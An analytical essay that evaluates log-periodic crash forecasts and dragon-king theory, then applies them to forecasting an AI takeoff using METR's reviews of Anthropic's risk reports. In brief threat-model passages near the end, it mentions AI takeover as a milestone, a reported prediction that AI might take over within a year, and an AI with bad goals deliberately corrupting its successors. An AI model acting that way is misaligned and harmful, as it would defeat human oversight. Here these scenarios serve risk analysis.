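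In the second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) covered seven bubbles and gave windows for four of them. In the third, in November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25. They later scored the forecasts, calling the scores "somewhat subjective", and gave at least 15 of the windows the top mark for timing and at least three the lowest. One successful forecast gave a 60 per cent window for cotton of only 12 to 13 November.

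However, at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used. The successes therefore mostly reflect a single fall across many markets. Someone who picked 25 rising assets that week without any model might also have done well.

Sornette and colleagues expected most of their cases to be moderate bubbles, so these rounds also provide little evidence about dragon kings. Great crashes happen only once or twice a decade, and a proper test of predicting them could take longer than an academic career. A fall of 11 or 13 per cent over a month or two is much smaller and slower than the crash of 1987.

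### How precisely prices determine the end date

Even if a bubble follows the formula exactly, noise in the prices can make its end date hard to estimate. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. For the run-up to Hong Kong's 1987 crash, the fit was at least a billion times more sensitive to one combination than to another. The end date t* is among the parameters that affect the fit least. Moving it changes the fit very little if the oscillations shift to compensate, so a slight change in the data can move the estimated date a long way.

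To measure the resulting error, they used the formula itself to generate 1,000 price histories, with noise like that of the Hong Kong market before 1987. The average estimated end date converged on the true one almost three months in advance. But a forecaster has only one history, and in a single history the standard deviation of the error was about half the time left. With 100 days to go, the 95 per cent range therefore stretched from the present to 200 days ahead, which Brée and colleagues said meant the crash could come on any day.

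At that level of error, a 60 per cent window issued 25 days before the end should be about three weeks wide, but the window for Shanghai was only ten days. Brée and colleagues think the usual method underestimates the uncertainty, because the spread of predicted dates from overlapping periods doesn't necessarily match the true error. They chose the 1987 run-up because the formula fits it unusually well, so other bubbles should be harder to date.

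Johansen and Sornette fitted a curve to prices before Hong Kong's 1980 crash that predicted the crash three days after the last data point. Brée and Joseph reproduced that fit but also found one that matched the prices slightly better and put the crash 52 days after the last data point. The better fit's value of m was outside the accepted range, so the earlier studies would not have treated it as a warning. The choice between the two dates therefore depended more on the accepted ranges than on the prices.

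Sornette and Johansen argued in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001) that a fit can "lock in" on the oscillations and find the end date much more reliably than a smooth curve could. But when Brée and colleagues removed the oscillations and fitted real prices again, the estimated end date became only slightly less precise. Later work, such as *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011), tried to improve the fitting. Brée and colleagues thought that Bayesian methods could produce trustworthy probabilities. Such methods would make the predicted windows reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but wouldn't necessarily make them narrower.

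### Missed crashes and false alarms

Brée and Joseph also tested whether the accepted parameter ranges identify crashes. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25 per cent within 60 weekdays of a one-year high, and found 11 in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. The best fit was within the ranges before seven of them, but six of those seven were among the eight crashes that Johansen and Sornette had already studied when they set the ranges. The other three crashes were in 1981, 2000 and 2007, and the best fit was within the ranges only before the 2007 crash. The model correctly predicted the day that crash began, though with data that ran almost up to that day.

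They found other signs of flexibility in the earlier studies. For half of the eight Hong Kong bubbles, Johansen and Sornette had moved the starting date past the market's low point, in one case by three years. The theory requires the expected price to rise throughout a bubble, since investors need compensation for the risk of a crash, but 18 of the 30 published curves that Brée and Joseph checked fell at some point. Later versions of the model avoid this by restricting the size of the oscillations. When Bothmer and Meister applied that restriction to the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, it flagged only 65 of the 229 periods followed by a crash within a year.

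False alarms are a problem too. One study found five bubbles in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 and reported that each had preceded a well-known crash. Brée and colleagues counted 12 falls of more than 15 per cent within 12 weeks in the same period, and only two matched the five bubbles. By that standard, three alarms were false and ten crashes came without warning. Some of the ten may have had outside causes, which the model isn't meant to detect, but that would not explain the false alarms.

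Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, found that the oscillations in the S&P 500 before October 1987 were not statistically significant without the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen replied that he had discarded the most useful data and that they would never have made a prediction so early. Their point about the data is sound, because with ω = 6.36 the formula goes through only 1.6 oscillations between five years and one year before the end, and another 2.5 between one year and one month before it. But relying on late data also limits how much warning the method can give. They said their own predictions used data that ended within a few months of t*. They also conceded that they had not previously set out a precise method for predicting crashes.

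Feigenbaum also questioned whether crashes are dragon kings at all. He examined the claim that the largest falls in the S&P 500 need a separate mechanism and found the evidence unconvincing. If he is right, even an excellent record of predicting crashes would not show that dragon kings come with warning signs.

### What the method promises

Sornette claims to predict when a bubble will end, but not that it will end in a crash. Yan and colleagues cite preliminary work in which about a third of bubbles ended smoothly. Limiting the claim in this way is sensible, but it makes the forecasts easier to confirm, because a crash, a pause or a slower rise can each count as the end of a bubble.

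Yan and colleagues also adapted the model to predict rebounds in falling markets. They reported that it performed significantly better than chance on data they had not used to build it. That is better evidence than a list of selected successes, although it concerns rebounds, not crashes.

By 2026, Sornette put less emphasis on predicting dates. In his proposal for a geopolitical crisis observatory, he argues that the important question is whether a system has become so sensitive that a small disturbance could cause a large change. In 2009, he compared such a system to a ruler balanced upright on a finger, which will fall, and it hardly matters which breath of air tips it over. The observatory would map what might happen after different shocks, without trying to predict the date of the next crisis.

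Sornette now describes the Financial Crisis Observatory's main achievement as diagnosing unstable markets, not producing simple predictions, though he still thinks its model can narrow down when a change is likely. One of the two hypotheses in the 2009 experiment was that forecasters could predict a range of dates for the end of a bubble more reliably than chance, but the results do not establish this. Diagnosing instability is a more modest aim and fits the evidence better. It is also harder to test, because an unstable system may go for years without a disturbance that reveals its condition. Sornette says a suitable observatory would have detected growing links between military and energy news before the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, but he made this claim after the crisis.

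### Dragon kings without precursors

Sornette and Ouillon think that only some dragon kings give warning, depending on how they develop. If small events interact and build up into a large one, their pattern may change beforehand. Forecasters can then look for early signs: the system takes longer to recover from disturbances, its fluctuations grow, distant parts start to move together, or it begins to flicker between two states. These signs can show that a transition is approaching, but not when it will happen.

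Observers also need to know where to look. Everyone can follow a market's price, but someone trying to predict an earthquake has to guess where it will happen and how large an area around it might show precursors. Sornette and Ouillon note that researchers studying past earthquakes often searched for precursors in areas much larger than the earthquakes themselves.

Other dragon kings may depend only on the size of the system and arrive at random times. In that case, forecasters can estimate only a long-run probability. Suppose such an event happens once every 200 years on average. The chance of one in the next ten years is then 4.9 per cent, however long ago the last one happened. Good records could make that figure very accurate, but forecasters could not tell from monitoring the system that the next event was close.

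Some dragon kings may instead come at fairly regular intervals. In the rats given the highest dose of the seizure-inducing drug, the time between seizures tended towards a typical length. An observer could use that interval to estimate when the next seizure would come, without detecting any precursor.

The statistical tests for dragon kings use only the sizes of events, so they cannot distinguish these cases. An event can pass every test even if its timing was impossible to predict.

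## How predictable would the takeoff be under each answer?

A forecast of an AI takeoff can cover whether it will happen, when, how high capability will rise before growth slows, and what will follow. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Sornette's market forecasts, for instance, gave a window for the end of a bubble without claiming that a crash would follow.

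A predicted date also has to specify a milestone. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six: AI with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, AI research without people in the loop, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction. The blow-up date of a hyperbola, t*, is not one of them. The formula must fail before t*, so any milestone that capability reaches while still following the curve comes before t* too.

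### Extrapolating a single trend

If one law has governed progress all along, an observer can fit a curve to past data and extend it to predict the takeoff. The takeoff will then happen as long as the law continues to hold. That is a big assumption, because population and output both fell below their hyperbolic trends in the twentieth century, and Roodman's median blow-up year of 2047 assumes that output will start accelerating again.

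The date is hard to predict even if the law holds exactly. The time left is 1/(bg), where b is the feedback exponent and g is the current growth rate. Suppose capability is growing at a rate that would double it in a year, so g is 0.69 per year.

| Exponent b | Years until t* | Growth over the past year | Growth over the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 69% | 226% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 81% | 134% |
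| 0.25 | 5.8 | 90% | 114% |
| 0 | No blow-up | 100% | 100% |

The four futures are very different, but growth over the past six months was between 35 and 41 per cent in every row. This similarity may be partly why several kinds of accelerating curve predicted well in Epoch AI's comparison.

An observer could estimate b by measuring the growth rate g twice, a year apart, because 1/g falls by b each year. If the true value of b is 0.5 and each measurement is typically off by 10 per cent, the estimate of b is typically off by about 0.24. An overestimate of that size would put the blow-up date 1.9 years away, and an underestimate would put it 5.6 years away. A longer record would reduce the error only if b and the pace had stayed the same throughout.

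Data from METR's study of Anthropic show how much this matters. If the growth rate has risen R-fold over some period, a hyperbola reaches t* after a further 1/(R − 1) times that period, whatever b is. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a baseline whose midpoint was about 22 months earlier. Its central estimate is that the growth rate doubled, which would put t* another 22 months away, in August 2028. But the full range Lorica reports, from 1.1 to 2.9, would put t* anywhere from autumn 2027 to 2045. METR made no such extrapolation.

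The sum of two steady exponential trends can also look hyperbolic. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A hyperbola through those three rates would reach infinity around 2029. But Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, while Anthropic's share of the total has risen. If both companies keep to their own trends, total growth will approach tenfold a year but never exceed it.

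### Why the curve doesn't show how high it will go

Suppose b is 0.5 and the blow-up date is 2.9 years away, as in the second row of the table. If capability follows the hyperbola until it hits a hard ceiling, growth stops 33 days before t* for a ceiling at 1,000 times the present level, and one day before t* for a ceiling at a million times that level. The two histories are identical until the last 33 days, so earlier capability data cannot show which ceiling lies ahead. A ceiling that slowed growth gradually would give some earlier hints, but noisy measurements could easily hide them.

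Learning about the ceiling requires a different kind of evidence. Ord describes several possible limits, some much lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Growth might stop well before that point if silicon chips or neural networks reach their limits, or if nobody can get suitable training data. Engineers can study these limits today without knowing whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic.

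Ord's warning about measures that become infinite at perfect reliability also applies to METR's time horizon, which could become infinite even for an AI that lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience. A forecaster could correctly predict when that would happen and still overestimate what the AI could do.

Forecasters disagree about what METR's findings imply about height. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI will automate AI research, but no evidence about whether such an AI would go on to surpass experts in every field. Progress might stall for lack of data from outside AI research, for example. Mowshowitz expects AI to surpass experts soon after it takes over AI research, because it can then build better AI. That is reasonable, but it depends on what the AI could do to remove obstacles. Tadepalli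 is right that a measured speed-up doesn't settle whether AI would surpass experts in every field.

The trend is even less informative about the aftermath. The growth equation has no terms for people, companies or governments, so its solution is the same whether people keep control of AI or lose it.

### Watching the mechanism

If the takeoff is a dragon king with precursors, observers should monitor the mechanism that would drive it. The most useful quantities are probably the share of AI research that AI does and Ord's generation time. In the research model with fixed human labour and compute, AI's share rises while progress is still slowing down, so observers would see a warning in the share before they saw one in the progress curve.

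Forecasters have already moved in this direction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they were dissatisfied with extrapolating METR's time horizons because people disagreed about whether the trend was faster than exponential, which led to "vastly different predictions", and because nobody knew what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation.

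Sornette's proposed crisis observatory would use a similar measure, the extent to which earlier activity in a system triggers later activity. Suppose each event directly triggers n others on average. If n is below one, an event and all the events that follow from it add up to an average of 1/(1 − n). That total is 2 when n is 0.5, 10 when n is 0.9 and 100 when n is 0.99. A rise in n is therefore a warning that the system is becoming more sensitive, even if no large event has happened yet. For an AI company, the corresponding measure is how much further progress each improvement in its AI causes.

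Sornette also warns that news reports give too much credit to visible triggers and too little to the conditions that let a small disturbance grow. By analogy, the release of one impressive model might look like the start of a takeoff even though the feedback had already been strengthening inside companies for months.

The takeoff is hard to date even if we watch the mechanism. In the research model's example, b is 0.2 once AI does all the research, so if capability is doubling once a year, 7.2 years remain. If λ and β are each off by 0.1, b could be 0.4, leaving 3.6 years, or zero, in which case there is no blow-up. Ord points out more generally that the outcome is extremely sensitive near the boundary between kinds of growth, while measurements of intelligence are rough.

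Observers may also misidentify what is causing the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the feedback from AI is weaker than the speed-up alone would suggest. The November update's forecasts for AI that can replace the best human researchers ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. That range is fairly narrow, but the forecasting methods share much of their evidence, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

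We can infer from the mechanism something about how high the curve could go. A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow, but the level it eventually reaches still depends on the ceilings Ord describes.

It also gives some information about the aftermath. Ord argues that AI doing AI research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. A single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt its successors. Each new model might be so much better than the last that society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate ones. The leading company could also gain a decisive advantage over a rival only a few months behind. These are only possibilities, but they follow from who does the research and how quickly, and an observer can investigate both beforehand.

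Christiano's recent views show that a continuous takeoff could still end badly. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

### Takeoffs that give no warning

A dragon king without precursors would have its own mechanism, but nothing observable would show that it was about to start. Yudkowsky has suggested that a small change in design could produce a far more capable mind, and a takeoff that began this way might be an example. Researchers could know that such a change was possible without knowing whether someone would find it next month or in 30 years.

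For other dragon kings of this kind, forecasters can estimate a long-run frequency from past events. There have been no AI takeoffs, so any estimate depends heavily on when the count of years starts. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate without using any information about what AI can do. Under this rule, an event that hasn't happened in n years has a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of happening in the next m years. If the count starts with the beginning of AI research, about 70 years ago, the chance of a takeoff in the next decade is 12 per cent. If it starts with the beginning of farming, about 12,000 years ago, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent.

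If a takeoff had no precursors, its size could be easier to predict than its date. If researchers know how much today's chips could do with much better software, they can estimate how far capability could rise as soon as somebody finds that software. The useful evidence is the gap between what the chips do now and what they could do, and how many people are trying to close it. Governments would have to prepare in advance because no warning would come.

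For people who follow AI, a takeoff would no longer be a black swan merely because it happened, since forecasters now publish dates for it. But its date and effects could still surprise everyone. Someone who expects that kind of surprise has no particular indicator to watch and can only prepare for a wide range of outcomes, for example by making sure essential services can run without AI.

| Answer | Will it happen? | When? | How high? | What follows? | What to watch |
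|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trend | Yes, if the law holds | A date with a wide margin | Unknown | Unknown | Growth rates over a long period |
| Dragon king with precursors | More likely as the feedback strengthens | A window that may narrow late | Partly known from technical limits | Some risks foreseeable | AI's share of research, generation time |
| Dragon king without precursors | A rough probability | Unknown | Perhaps known from technical limits | Some risks foreseeable | Unused potential of existing chips |
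| Black swan | Unforeseen | Unforeseen | Unforeseen | Unforeseen | No specific indicator |

### Laboratories and outsiders

A takeoff could be a dragon king with precursors for the company building the AI and a black swan for almost everyone else. Companies can see how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly they train new models and how good their unreleased models are. Outsiders mostly see finished products and what the companies choose to publish.

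For example, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public version would not have known how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

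In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If capability doubles once a year, that delay is tolerable. If it is doubling every three months on a hyperbola with b = 0.5, the blow-up date is only about 38 weeks away, and the delay uses up 43 per cent of that time.

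Publishing this evidence sooner would help the public judge how close a takeoff is, but it may also bring the takeoff closer. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Reporting generation times to governments, as Ord suggests, might avoid some of this problem, since a company could disclose how long training takes without explaining how it trains.

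Better access doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

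Insiders have nevertheless had the better record recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected in 6 months usually took between 6 and 18. Todd's own forecast from March 2025, which extended existing trends, also underestimated progress.

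This may show the value of inside information, but company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and such predictions will look accurate whenever progress happens to be fast. An unexpected slowdown would better test whether they knew something outsiders didn't.

Outsiders have also been reluctant to extend the growth they expect in the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, slightly more than one doubling. Reaching eight hours would take slightly more than one further doubling, but the experts' median date for that was 2030. The public expected three hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours only in 2037. Both forecasts imply a sharp slowdown immediately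 after the first doubling. Superforecasters were more consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028.

Forecasts can change quickly when new evidence arrives. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, the group forecast that it would arrive in 2027, at least a year earlier than his August date. METR's report influenced the new forecast more than any other evidence.

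On a hyperbola, modest evidence could justify an even larger revision. Suppose again that capability is now growing at a rate that would double it in a year. It would have grown by 88 per cent over the past year if t* is five years away, and by 75 per cent if t* is two years away. Kokotajlo's date is for a level of capability, not a blow-up, but Mowshowitz notes that small changes in acceleration can also shift such dates dramatically.

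If a takeoff had detectable precursors, we would expect forecasts to change as evidence arrived. But forecasters can also overreact to a striking report. Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions were in the right direction but that some people went too far. He also argues that forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their research was going. If he is right, part of the warning had been public for months, but outsiders didn't believe it until METR had checked.
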